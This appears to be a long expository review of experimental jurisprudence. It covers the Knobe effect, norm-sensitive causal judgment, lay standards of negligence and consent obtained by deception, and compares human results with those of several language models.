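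Blame still affected the verdict, but less. In cases where people broke only the rule's text, the average ratings were 4.06 for blameless people and 4.74 for blameworthy ones, so the gap shrank from 1.77 points to 0.68. The researchers conclude that the effect is not an artifact of asking a single question. That seems right for the remaining gap, but much of the original gap may well have been an artifact. Most of the change came from the blameless people, whose average rose by about 1.5 points once participants could excuse them in another way. Struchiner and his coauthors had seen something similar when they added a question about blame. But the two experiments used different participants and wording, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much of the effect was about punishment.

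### What she knew and what she should have known

Blame usually depends on what a person knew. A guest who dirties the floor seems worse if she knows that her host wants it clean. But in the experiment with the shoe ban, which had 404 participants, verdicts on whether she broke the rule depended on whether she could have guessed its purpose, not on whether she knew it. For people who defeated only an obvious purpose, the average verdict was 2.80 out of 4 if they knew the purpose and 2.78 if they didn't. The later experiment with 1,204 people also found no effect of knowledge, and how easy the purpose was to guess influenced verdicts even when participants had only four seconds to answer.

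This result doesn't fit well with a simple theory on which people are more likely to say someone broke a rule the more they blame that person. But the researchers didn't measure blame in these experiments, and participants may have thought that anyone ought to know why a host bans shoes.

The experiments also concern knowledge of a rule's *purpose*. They don't test what people would say about a diner who doesn't know that her daughter has hidden a puppy in her bag. Criminal law is more concerned with ignorance of facts like this. Serious crimes usually require a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, such as an intention to cause harm or knowledge that harm will follow.

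### The chairman who didn't care

Moral evaluation also affects whether people think someone acted intentionally. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company. The vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. They start the program, and it harms the environment. A second group read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

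In the first group, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. In the second, 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern with 42 people who read about a lieutenant ordering his men up a hill without caring what happened to them. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, compared with 30% who said he had intentionally helped them when it took them out of danger. Researchers call this the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) reports that large multinational teams have since replicated the chairman result.

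Knobe's finding matters to law because a prosecutor may have to prove separately that the defendant caused harm and that he intended to. If the harm itself makes jurors more willing to call the act intentional, the prosecutor needs less other evidence of intent. An offense that requires only knowledge should be less affected, because both chairmen knew what would happen. But Knobe compared a harm with a benefit, which nobody would be prosecuted for, so his results don't show that a serious harm seems more intentional than a mild one. Experiments that vary the severity of the harm, some of them with judges, test that more directly.

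### A bias or part of the concept?

According to one explanation, "intentional" and "broke the rule" are descriptive concepts, and blame distorts how people apply them. If so, jurors who call the chairman's harm intentional are making a mistake that courts should try to prevent.

Knobe later argued that moral evaluation helps determine what counts as intentional, so the effect is not a bias. One possible explanation is that people expect a decent person to be reluctant to cause harm. By that standard, the chairman who is indifferent to harm seems willing to cause it, while indifference to helping seems unremarkable. If Knobe is right, an expert in the ordinary concept would also treat the two chairmen differently.

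The psychologists Uttich and Lombrozo proposed another explanation, according to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In their account, how intentional an act seems depends on whether it conforms to a norm of any kind, moral or not. If so, a side effect that broke a harmless convention should also seem more intentional than one that followed it.

The effects probably don't arise only because people use "broke the rule" to say that the dog owner deserves punishment, or "intentionally" to say that the chairman deserves blame. Knobe's participants also rated blame or praise, so they had another way to blame the chairman, and a gap remained in Penfold City.

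These experiments can't show whether the effect of blame reflects bias or competence, because both accounts predict that blame will raise the share of "yes" answers. The time-pressure results are some evidence for bias, since people give a rule's text more weight after a delay, as they might if they were correcting a snap moral reaction. But they still give some weight to the rule's purpose after the delay. A better test would show the same person both dog owners and ask whether the cruelty should make a difference. People who had merely been biased should then judge the two owners alike, as many participants did with the cases in the study of moral luck.

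The answer affects how to describe a jury that acquits someone who broke the letter of the law for a good reason. Lawyers call this jury nullification and usually see it as a refusal to apply the law. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that the jurors may instead be applying the law in the way people ordinarily understand rules. They also argue that their results challenge legal positivism, Hart's view that law and morality are conceptually distinct. A positivist could reply that ordinary people confuse whether someone broke a law with whether a court should enforce it. On the second question, Engelmann, de Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Apply the Laws, if They are Good*, found that people's moral evaluation of a law predicts whether they think judges should enforce it.

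### Early models and the chairman

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports a test of GPT-3.5 on the chairman cases. Every run gave him the highest degree of blame for the harm, and 99.2% gave him the highest degree of praise for the help. In Knobe's two experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise. The model's answers did not show this asymmetry, which Knobe thought might explain the effect, and they were so uniform that the researchers couldn't run the analysis they had planned.

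Almeida and colleagues then repeated eight experiments on moral and legal judgment with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, usually with 100 runs per model. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always classified the chairman's harm to the environment as intentional and never classified his help as intentional. This is a difference of 100 percentage points, compared with 59 in Knobe's experiment, even though the researchers had chosen high temperatures to get varied answers. Llama 2 showed a weaker effect.

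The models' results were closer to people's in the rule-value experiment. All four models gave good purposes more weight than evil ones, and GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.92, compared with 0.59 to 0.65 for the others. The models' answers also varied almost as much as people's. But disapproval of the person explained the difference between good and evil purposes in people's judgments, while the purpose's moral value still affected GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's judgments after the researchers controlled for disapproval. Almeida and colleagues did not repeat the experiments with blameworthy people like the cruel dog owner.

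In another experiment, on hindsight, participants judged someone's conduct after learning whether it had turned out badly. The largest effect among people was 0.83 standard deviations, while the significant effects among models ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Part of the gap comes from the measure, which divides the difference in averages by the spread of the answers. The models' answers had only about half the human spread, so the same difference would have looked nearly twice as large. That isn't enough to explain a value of 5.97, so the models did exaggerate the effect.

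People considered a capable adult's consent at least as valid when she hadn't thought the decision through as when she had, but the models rated such consent as less valid. The models' judgments of causation also matched people's poorly.

### Before and after chat training

These models are now obsolete, and the chairman's story was already famous when developers trained them. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) asked where the effect comes from. They compared open models before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model read 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect, and rated how intentional the side effect was on a scale from 0 to 10. In one scenario, a man releases a gadget to meet a deadline, although he knows it will kill babies.

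| | Gap before fine-tuning | Harmful, after | Helpful, after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

The effect was nearly absent before fine-tuning and clear afterwards. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning brings out an asymmetry that was latent in the training text, because it rewards consistent judgments that people like. Another possibility is that the original models barely followed the task. Their average ratings stayed between about 3.5 and 5.6 for both harmful and helpful effects, which could happen if the models picked numbers with little regard to the story. Checking whether they rated deliberate acts higher than accidents would help to decide between these explanations.

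The paper concludes that models often amplify human biases, but its table supports this only for Gemma. Llama and Mistral showed about half the human gap. The human figures are rough estimates because they come from 22 people who judged 20 of the scenarios.

The researchers could also remove the effect by replacing the internal signals at a single layer of a fine-tuned model with those from its original version. This reduced the gap to 0.03 or less in the three models they tried, with only small average losses on general benchmarks. They describe this as removing a bias, but if moral evaluation is part of the concept of intentional action, the change made the models worse at applying that concept. A small gap also doesn't show whether the altered models still distinguished intentional from accidental effects, because a model that rates everything 5 would have a gap of zero.

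Newer models don't reliably reproduce such effects. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, through twelve classic experiments, including Knobe's. It scored, from 0 to 1, the probability that the models' data and the human data supported the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. The best combination of model and instructions scored 0.53, and the average was about 0.40. Individual results clustered near 0 and 1, so the models tended either to reproduce an effect or to miss it almost entirely. The overall scores don't show whether the models reproduced Knobe's chairman result. But the models recognized most of the experiments and still often failed to reproduce the results, so a model may not show the side-effect effect even if its training data described it.

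## How broken norms affect judgments of cause and negligence

People's judgments about whether someone caused a problem depend partly on whether he did something wrong, even though causation seems like a plain question of fact. In 2008 Knobe and Ben Fraser asked 18 students about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are supposed to buy their own, but in practice both take them. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

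The students rated how far each person had caused the problem, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 2.2 for Professor Smith and −1.2 for the assistant, even though each took one pen and the receptionist would have had one left if either of them hadn't taken one.

*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes several follow-ups. Participants were less inclined to say that Smith caused the problem when the story let professors take pens too. In another version, the prescriptive norm conflicted with the statistical one. Only assistants were allowed to take pens, but they never did, while professors always did. Participants still tended to pick the professor as the cause. In a study of abortion and euthanasia, people with opposing moral views also gave opposing answers about what the person performing the act had caused.

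People also tend to see an event as a cause when it is merely unusual. A forest fire started by a match also needs oxygen, but we call the match the cause, presumably because oxygen is always there.

### Imagining a different morning

Icard and colleagues explain these results with the idea that people judging a cause imagine alternative versions of events, and that normal versions come to mind more often. Icard and Knobe (2016) had proposed this idea a year earlier in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*.

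Take someone who wonders whether Smith caused the shortage. Sometimes she imagines that he took no pen. She then keeps the assistant's act as it was and checks whether the problem would have disappeared, which tests whether Smith's act was necessary. At other times she imagines that he did take a pen and lets the rest of the morning vary. She then checks whether the problem would still have arisen, which tests whether his act was sufficient. If P(C) is the normality of the act, from 0 to 1, the two checks combine as follows:

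causal strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

For purely statistical norms, P(C) is the event's probability. In the pen case, P(C) also reflects what the rules allow, so Smith's act has a low value even though professors often take pens.

The problem arises only if both people take a pen, so the necessity of each act is 1. The sufficiency of each act equals the normality of the other one, P(A), because one pen-taker causes a shortage only if the other joins in. The strength is then 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A). With a normality of 0.1 for Smith's act and 0.9 for the assistant's, this gives

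Smith: 1 − 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

assistant: 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

Now suppose the receptionist needed every pen on her desk, so that the loss of a single one would have been enough. Neither act was necessary, since the other would have caused the problem anyway, and each was sufficient. The formula reduces to P(C), and the ranking reverses:

| | Normality | Both acts needed | Either act enough |
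|---|---|---|---|
| Professor Smith | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Assistant | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

The formula also implies that one event can seem less of a cause because a different event was abnormal. In a 2015 experiment, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than 2. In another version, the dice have to total more than 11. Both times he gets heads and rolls a 12. With the true probabilities, the formula gives the coin a strength of 0.99 in the first game and 0.51 in the second, and participants were less inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin when the roll he needed was unlikely. If either heads or a high enough roll is sufficient to win, the formula gives the coin 0.5 in both games, and participants' answers did not differ between them.

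The fair test of the formula is whether ratings move in the direction it implies, not whether they match these values, because nobody has measured the right inputs for the pen case. The size of the predicted change depends heavily on those inputs. If professors may take pens, so that Smith's act also has a normality of 0.9, his causal strength falls only from 0.99 to 0.91. But if the assistant's act had a normality of 0.5, the same change in the normality of Smith's act would lower his strength from 0.95 to 0.55.

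### When breaking a rule makes someone less of a cause

Most surprisingly, the formula implies that a rule-breaker should seem *less* of a cause when either person's act would have been enough. In one of the stories Icard and colleagues used to test this, Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same moment and set off a motion detector. Suzy always acts properly. Depending on the version, Billy is either supposed to be there or has been told to stay away, and the detector needs either two people or only one to go off. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the outcome, and 426 remained after the researchers excluded those who misremembered the story. In a second experiment, with 370 people, the event in question was unusual instead of forbidden.

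| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Billy follows the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Billy breaks the rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Usual event | 4.58 | 4.67 |
| Unusual event | 5.58 | 3.89 |

In both experiments, abnormality raised the ratings when both causes were needed and lowered them when either was enough.

This result is hard to reconcile with the main rival explanations. The psychologist Mark Alicke holds that people who want to blame someone exaggerate his causal role to justify the blame. In one of his experiments, people saw a speeding driver as more of a cause of his accident if he was rushing home to hide cocaine than if he was rushing to hide an anniversary present. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann suspect that the wording of the question produces the effect. "Who caused the problem?" can mean "Who is responsible for it?", and people who take it that way will name the professor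 even if their idea of causation is ordinary. On either account, breaking the rule should raise Billy's rating, or at least not lower it, however the detector works.

But blame may still explain part of the effect. Breaking a rule raised Billy's rating by 2.24 points when both people were needed and lowered it by only 0.93 when one was enough. For events that were merely unusual, where there is less to blame anyone for, the two changes were nearly equal, at 1.00 and 0.78. This is what we would expect if blame raises a rule-breaker's rating in every case, on top of the effect of imagined alternatives. The two experiments used different stories, so the comparison is only suggestive. Breaking a rule also raised the rating less in the one story with a good outcome, about starting a car, than in the others, which may also reflect blame. Icard and colleagues accept that participants may have been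 reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good result, and that several processes may operate together.

Participants' judgments could also depend on what the people in a story know. Kirfel and Lagnado point out in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition* that studies of norms and causes often neglect this. Someone told to stay out of a room may have less reason to expect other people to be there, and participants may take that into account.

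### From the pens to proximate cause

Courts usually ask first whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Too many things pass this test, including the assistant taking a pen and the presence of oxygen in the forest. So courts also require the act to be a "proximate" cause, meaning one connected closely enough to the harm to justify liability. Skeptics have long suspected that judges decide whether a cause is proximate on policy grounds and then present the decision as a finding about causation.

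In *Proximate Cause Explained* (2021), Knobe and the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro argue instead that judges apply the ordinary notion of cause, which is itself sensitive to norms. Suppose a garage returns a repaired car to its owner, who drives it drunk and hits a cyclist. The collision would not have happened without the repair, but only the driver did anything wrong. With the same inputs as for the pens, the driver's causal strength is 0.99 and the garage's is 0.19. In tort law, a later wrongful act like the driver's can be a "superseding" cause that relieves the earlier actor of liability.

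If Knobe and Shapiro are right, jurors who identify the wrongdoer as the cause aren't necessarily confusing causation with fault. The legal scholar Felipe Jiménez replied the same year that lay intuitions are a doubtful guide to a technical concept like proximate cause. But according to *The Generative Reasonable Person*, he grants that the concept of reasonableness invites or even requires the use of lay understandings.

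### Models and the merry-go-round horse

Researchers have given language models another story about Billy, who climbs without permission onto a merry-go-round horse that can support only one child. Suzy is already on it, and the horse breaks. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 144 such stories from 20 papers and got 25 yes/no answers from people for each. They labeled every story for six factors: whether both causes were needed, whether the agent knew what would happen, whether the norm was prescriptive or statistical, whether the event was abnormal, whether it was an act or an omission, and when it occurred.

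Clear majorities said "yes" to 48 stories and "no" to 50. The other 46 counted as ambiguous because 40% to 60% of people said "yes". GPT-4 agreed with this three-way classification on 43.1% of the stories, the best result of any model. Answering "no" to every story would have scored 35%. As with the insurance scenarios, a perfect score wasn't possible because too few people judged each story.

The effects of individual factors show more about where models and people differed. An abnormal event raised people's "yes" answers by about 25 percentage points. The smallest models showed no such tendency, while one version of GPT-3.5 showed a stronger one than people did. That version and ChatGPT also responded more to broken statistical norms than to broken prescriptive ones, whereas people, GPT-4 and the first Claude responded more to prescriptive ones. These results are averages over stories that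 differ in many other ways, so they are less reliable than a comparison of two versions of the same story. Still, a related GPT-3.5 model could identify the factors in a story with 85.5% accuracy after seeing a few examples. It could evidently identify that Billy had broken a rule, so it probably differed from people in how it used that fact.

*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested later models on 1,093 stories, most of which GPT-4o had produced by rewriting older ones. Seven ordinary chat models matched the majority verdict on 59% to 65% of the stories. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, matched it on 57% and 55%, hardly better than the 54% they would have scored by always answering "yes". Four people who judged a sample of 100 stories averaged 66%.

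The human score looks poor because the benchmark, like Tobia's error rates for "vehicle", counts everyone in the minority as wrong. An average person's score is therefore roughly the average share of people who give the majority answer, and in an older set of stories it was 69.6%. A model that scores 65% may be wrong on different stories from the ones that divide people.

Zhang and colleagues then led the models through a fixed procedure. The model first decides whether an event was necessary or sufficient for the outcome. If several events were needed together, it answers "yes" for one that broke a norm or that someone intended. This raised GPT-4's score from 64% to 72% and DeepSeek-R1's from 57% to 70%. But the researchers had also used the procedure to check the rewritten stories, and it gave the official answer for every one. Those answers were carried over from the original stories without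 a new human vote, so some of the improvement may come from teaching the models the benchmark's own rule. When either of two simultaneous events would have been enough, that rule selects the one that bears more responsibility. It would probably select a rule-breaking Billy, whereas Icard's participants did the opposite.

All these models are several generations old. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compares more than 20 models with people on problems that also involve two causes and one effect, but it tests how they draw inferences from that structure, not whether they judge a rule-breaker to be the cause. Running the motion-detector stories on a current model would be a better test than the pen story, because a model that simply names the wrongdoer would fail the version in which one person is enough to cause the outcome.

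### What a reasonable person would have done

Judging a defendant negligent means judging that he broke a norm, because a defendant is negligent if he took less care than a reasonable person would have. "Reasonable" could refer to what people usually do or to what they ought to do.

In 1837, an English court referred to a man of "ordinary prudence", which suggests that the standard is the care people usually take. But whole communities can be careless. In a case about a tugboat, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so necessary that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it. He later gave a formula for how much care people ought to take, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden B is less than the probability P of an accident times the loss L. Suppose icy steps carry a 1% risk of a $5,000 injury, so that P × L is $50. A shopkeeper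 who fails to remove the risk with salt is negligent if the salt costs $20, but not if it costs $80.

Jaeger (2021) distinguishes two views on which reasonableness depends on how people actually behave. A pedestrian slips on a banana peel that 25% of people would have noticed. If the reasonable person is average, the pedestrian wasn't negligent, because most people would have slipped too. If the reasonable person is more careful than most, for example at the 90th percentile, the pedestrian was negligent. Unlike Hand's formula, even this stricter standard cannot require what nobody would do.

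Jaeger then had 99 people judge four accidents. For each accident, participants read whether 90% or only 10% of people take the precaution that the defendant had omitted, and whether the precaution was cheap enough to be worth taking under Hand's formula. He combined each participant's verdict and confidence into a 21-point score. Scores averaged 4.98 points higher when the omitted precaution was common (15.25) than when it was rare (10.27). They were only 1.1 points higher when the precaution was worth its cost, a difference that could be due to chance.

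The result fits poorly with economic theories of negligence, but it doesn't show that people ignore cost. The true effect of cost could be as large as 2.6 points. Moving the share of people who take the precaution from 10% to 90% covers most of the possible range, whereas a precaution can always be made cheaper or more expensive. People may also take a precaution's popularity as a sign that it is worth the trouble. The experiment doesn't support the simple average view either. That view predicts a clear acquittal when nine people in ten skip the precaution, but the score was close to the middle of the scale.

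This better fits Tobia's (2018) argument, in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, that judgments of reasonableness combine the average with the ideal. If trials are typically delayed by four months and the ideal delay is two months, people would be expected to call a delay between the two reasonable, perhaps ten or eleven weeks. Tobia tested quantities like this and found that the average answer for the reasonable amount tended to lie between the typical and the ideal, although this could also happen if some people named the typical amount and others the ideal. Adam Bear and Knobe had earlier found the same pattern for "normal" amounts, such as hours of television watched in a day or lies told in a week. So the combination of the usual and the proper that Icard and colleagues use to explain judgments of cause also appears in judgments of what is normal.

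Tobia also gives a legal argument for combining the average and the ideal. The law treats some killings as less serious if the killer had a reasonable provocation. Ideally nobody would kill when provoked, so no killing would qualify under a purely ideal standard. A purely average standard would excuse any prejudice that is common enough.

Outcomes may also influence jurors. *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* reports three studies suggesting that the outcome of someone's conduct affects how reasonable it seems to people. Juries almost always see conduct that ended badly, because hardly anyone sues over a skipped precaution that caused no harm.

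### The negligence experiment with models

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel repeated Jaeger's study with seven models and 99 personas, such as a 61-year-old homeowner with a high school education who leans Democratic. In what he calls a silicon randomized controlled trial, he compared scores between versions of an accident instead of relying on their absolute level, because a model's 6 out of 10 may not mean the same thing as a person's.

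| Change in score | People | Models with personas | Models without personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution is common | 4.98 | 9.71 | 8.50 |
| Precaution is worth its cost | 1.11 | 4.41 | 6.75 |

Like people, the models gave more weight to what others do than to cost. When given personas, six of the seven showed this ranking, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the exception. Arbel argues that they can't have learned it from legal texts, which emphasize costs and treat custom only as evidence. The argument is reasonable, but the models may have learned the ranking from Jaeger's article, which describes it outright and had been available for years. When Arbel repeated a study of consent obtained by lies, he found another lay pattern that departs from doctrine.

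The personas brought the effect of cost closer to the human figure, perhaps because a chatbot's default answers lean toward textbook economics, but moved the effect of commonness further from its human figure. With the personas, commonness had about 2.2 times the effect of cost. The human ratio is 4.5, but the effect of cost is uncertain enough that the true ratio could be close to 2.

The models failed more clearly on the sizes of the effects, since on average both were well outside the range consistent with Jaeger's data. Mistral Medium came closest overall, with 7.42 and 1.69. It wasn't the closest model in the consent study, so the best model for one legal question may not be the best for another. A lawyer preparing a case about a missing handrail might use such a simulation to decide whether to focus on what other hotels do or on what a handrail costs, but it isn't suitable for estimating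 how many jurors she would win over.

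## Whether consent survives deception

Many people who condemn someone for lying to get another person's agreement still say that the deceived person consented. They say this even though such a lie clearly breaks a norm, and broken norms affect people's judgments about rules, intentions and causes. The judgment matters because consent can make the difference between surgery and battery, or between a guest and a trespasser.

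### Why a lie might void consent

Most philosophers who write about consent think that a lie about something decisive invalidates consent. In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) discuss a case in which Riya has made clear to Owen that cheating is unacceptable to her. Owen falsely says he is single, and they sleep together. Bromwich and Millum argue that someone who consents gives up a right against a particular act. On their view, Riya gave up her right against sex with an unattached Owen, so her consent doesn't cover sex with an Owen who has a partner.

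In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), Dougherty argues that even a lie about one's attitude to pets invalidates consent if the other person would have refused on knowing the truth. He thinks each person is entitled to decide which features of a sexual encounter matter to her, and that a list of which lies count would take that decision away from her.

On this view, if consent fails because the act wasn't the one Riya agreed to, it should also fail when Owen honestly but wrongly believes that his divorce has gone through. Dougherty notes in *Deception and Consent*, a later survey of the debate, that many people will find this counterintuitive. A defender can reply that Owen would be blameless even though the sex was non-consensual. Another approach ties valid consent to duties of honesty, so that only a breach of duty voids it. But its defenders then have to say which duties count, and some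 deception seems permissible. For example, a car owner who misleads a customer about the lowest price he would accept can still make a valid deal.

The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld argues that rape law should require force. If sex without valid consent is rape, and consent is invalid whenever it depends on a lie, then a man commits rape if he gets a woman to sleep with him by lying about which college he attended. Rubenfeld considers that result absurd.

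American courts often repeat that fraud voids consent, but they apply the principle unevenly, as *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) recounts. In 1888 a New York court upheld the kidnapping conviction of a man who had promised a young woman a governess's job in Panama but meant to employ her in a brothel. Two years later, another New York court considered a case in which someone had lured a young man onto a ship to Mexico by lying about his pay as a railroad worker. It called this "a shabby trick, but not a crime" and found no kidnapping.

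### The married man and the surgeon

Sommers tested the principle on ordinary people in five studies. In each vignette of the first study, one person will agree to something only on a certain condition, and says yes after the other, who knows the condition, lies about it. In one, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank tells her that he isn't married. A hundred participants rated whether Ellen had consented, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 77, and about a third chose 100. Participants disapproved of Frank, rating his behavior 85 for wrongness and his likeability 13.

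Other participants judged other lies:

| Lie | Average consent rating |
|---|---|
| Police say they are looking for drugs but want to find guns | 82 |
| Frank says he isn't married | 77 |
| A seller denies that his house has termites | 73 |
| A researcher lies about the purpose of a study | 73 |
| A surgeon says insurance will cover an operation | 67 |
| A man denies having HIV and infects his partner | 49 |

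A nationally representative sample judged every case except the one about HIV, and its judgments did not differ significantly across the five. So attitudes to sex alone can't explain the result.

Ratings in the HIV case averaged 49, with a standard deviation of 42 points, close to the maximum of about 50 possible with that average. Most participants must have chosen ratings far from the middle, so the average seems to reflect disagreement between people more than shared doubt.

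Blame seems to affect judgments of consent less than judgments of rule-breaking. In one vignette, police lie to get into a man's home and find either child pornography that he made or an illegal recording of a musical. Participants thought much worse of him in the first version, but their consent ratings (72 and 78) did not differ significantly.

### Does "consent" just mean saying yes?

Sommers tested whether participants who said Ellen consented meant only that she said yes. In the test, Kevin gets Ann to sleep with him either by denying that he is married or by threatening to spread her embarrassing secret. Ann agrees in both cases, and other people had rated the lie and the threat about equally wrong. The average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat, so participants did not treat every agreement as consent. Many explained that Ann could have refused when Kevin lied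 but had no real choice when he blackmailed her.

Another experiment tested whether consent obtained by a lie makes what follows seem less wrong. Sophia is about to have ankle surgery, and her surgeon offers to fix a bunion on her other foot during the same operation. She wants this only if her insurance pays. In one version, he tells her truthfully that it won't, she refuses, and he operates on the bunion anyway. In the other, he tells her falsely that it will, she agrees, and he operates.

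Participants gave an average consent rating of 8 when Sophia had refused and 42 when the surgeon had deceived her. They also thought he deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes if he had lied first (5.04 out of 7, compared with 6.18). Sommers concludes that people treat agreement obtained by deception as real consent that carries moral force.

Sophia's case supports that conclusion only in part. Participants gave her "yes" some weight, but a rating of 42 is below the middle of the scale, and 60% of those who read about the lie would have voted as jurors that the surgeon committed battery. When he ignored her refusal, 69% would have, a difference that could be due to chance. It isn't clear why the other patient's rating was 67 after a similar lie about insurance. Perhaps operating on someone who is already unconscious for another reason seems more like taking advantage of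 her.

### The twin brother and the free trip

Most people think some lies void consent. In the fourth study, Alexandra spends the night with Mike. In the morning, his identical twin gets into her bed and pretends to be him, and she agrees to sex. The average consent rating was 26, compared with 79 when the man had lied about being married. Alexandra wanted to have sex with the man in front of her, so people don't treat wholehearted willingness as enough for consent.

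The twin's lie might void consent because it matters so much to Alexandra, or because it is about what she is agreeing to. These explanations usually lead to the same prediction, so the fifth study, with 604 participants, used cases in which they conflict. Steve needs to spend $50 more to earn a free trip to Europe, so he orders a toy to give to charity. One group read that the salesperson lied about the toy, telling him it was a bicycle when it was a camera. This is essential deception, but Steve hardly cares which toy he gives away. The other group read that the salesperson lied about whether the purchase counted toward the trip, which is material deception because the trip was all he wanted.

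Participants thought the lie about the trip mattered more to Steve, yet they saw more consent in that version. The same pattern appeared in a case about a tattoo and in one about Brett, who volunteers for a medical demonstration to help students learn. Participants saw less consent when the professor examined Brett's ears instead of his abdomen than when the students had already covered the material and learned nothing.

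Lawyers make a similar distinction between "fraud in the factum" (a lie about the act itself) and "fraud in the inducement" (a lie about the reasons for agreeing to it). This roughly fits the two kidnapping cases, since the young woman was deceived about the work she would do and the young man only about his pay.

The distinction has many critics. Dougherty explains that the result depends on how much detail the description of the act includes. If Ellen agreed to "sex", Frank's lie about being married was not about the act itself, but if she agreed to "sex with an unmarried man", it was. Participants apparently left his marital status out of the description, even though Ellen had made it a condition that he be unmarried. Sommers finds this troubling because consent is meant to let people decide by their own standards, while the lay view applies the same list of important features to everyone.

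Saying that essential lies void consent would also explain nothing if "essential" only meant "the kind of lie that voids consent". The fifth study measured how much each lie mattered to the victim, but the vignettes fixed which lie was essential. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) therefore looked for a measure that doesn't mention consent. One candidate, the "by" test, uses how people describe actions. We say that someone turned on the light by flipping a switch, but not that she flipped the switch by turning on the light. The "by" test predicted people's consent judgments, but another linguistic test, based on what someone is "basically doing", did not. This gives the idea of essence some independent support but doesn't explain why the structure of an action should decide whether someone may touch another person.

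### Able to decide, but not deciding

Philosophers object to deception because it prevents people from making an informed choice of their own. But ordinary people may not require such a choice for consent. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, asked about people who fail to make such a choice even though nobody lies to them. In one vignette, a doctor offers Marvin ankle surgery and he says yes. Depending on the version, he weighs the pros and cons, could weigh them but doesn't, or can't. Other vignettes concerned sex and letting the police into a home. A second study used only the surgery and specified the failure, such as acting on impulse, giving in to peer pressure or following a superstition.

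| Average on a 7-point scale | Thinks it through | Able to, but doesn't | Unable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid consent, first study | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| It was the right choice, first study | 5.05 | 4.19 | 3.47 |
| Valid consent, second study | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |

Participants recognized that a careless decision was more likely to be a bad one, but they didn't see it as less valid. Ratings were lower when the man lacked the capacity to decide, but still averaged above the midpoint of 4. So on average, people leaned toward accepting the consent of a man whom the vignette called "completely incapable" of weighing up pros and cons.

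The second study is weaker evidence that failing to think makes no difference. In the paper's analysis, the data favor that conclusion only slightly, and the researchers excluded 216 of the 600 participants for failing attention checks.

The result may help to explain why deception does so little to reduce judgments of consent. Frank's lie undermines this one decision of Ellen's but not her ability to make decisions, and people seem to care more about the ability. Some participants in the 2020 studies even blamed victims for not using that ability, saying that the woman should have asked around about the man or that the patient should have called his insurance company. Such blame can't be the whole explanation, though, because participants could also have blamed Ann for telling Kevin her secret.

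### Models and the salesperson's lie

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel also gave Steve's story to eight models, which answered as 202 personas. The table compares their average ratings with the human ones, again on a 7-point scale.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Consent after the lie about the item | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent after the lie about the trip | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| How much the lie about the item mattered | 5.46 | 5.00 |
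| How much the lie about the trip mattered | 6.31 | 6.41 |

Like people, the models rated the lie about the trip as more important to Steve and also as more compatible with consent. Seven of the eight models showed the difference in consent, and the exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed almost none. If each model had been equally likely to go either way, at least seven would have matched people only 3.5% of the time. But the models were trained on much of the same text, so their ratings are hardly independent. Sommers published her vignettes and results in 2020, so the training data may also have included them.

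Arbel argues that a model reciting legal doctrine would have given the opposite ordering, because the doctrinal test is whether a lie affected the victim's decision. That is true of the general principle, but the law's older distinction between the act and the inducement produces the same ordering that laypeople gave. The models could have learned that distinction from legal texts, which discuss it at length.

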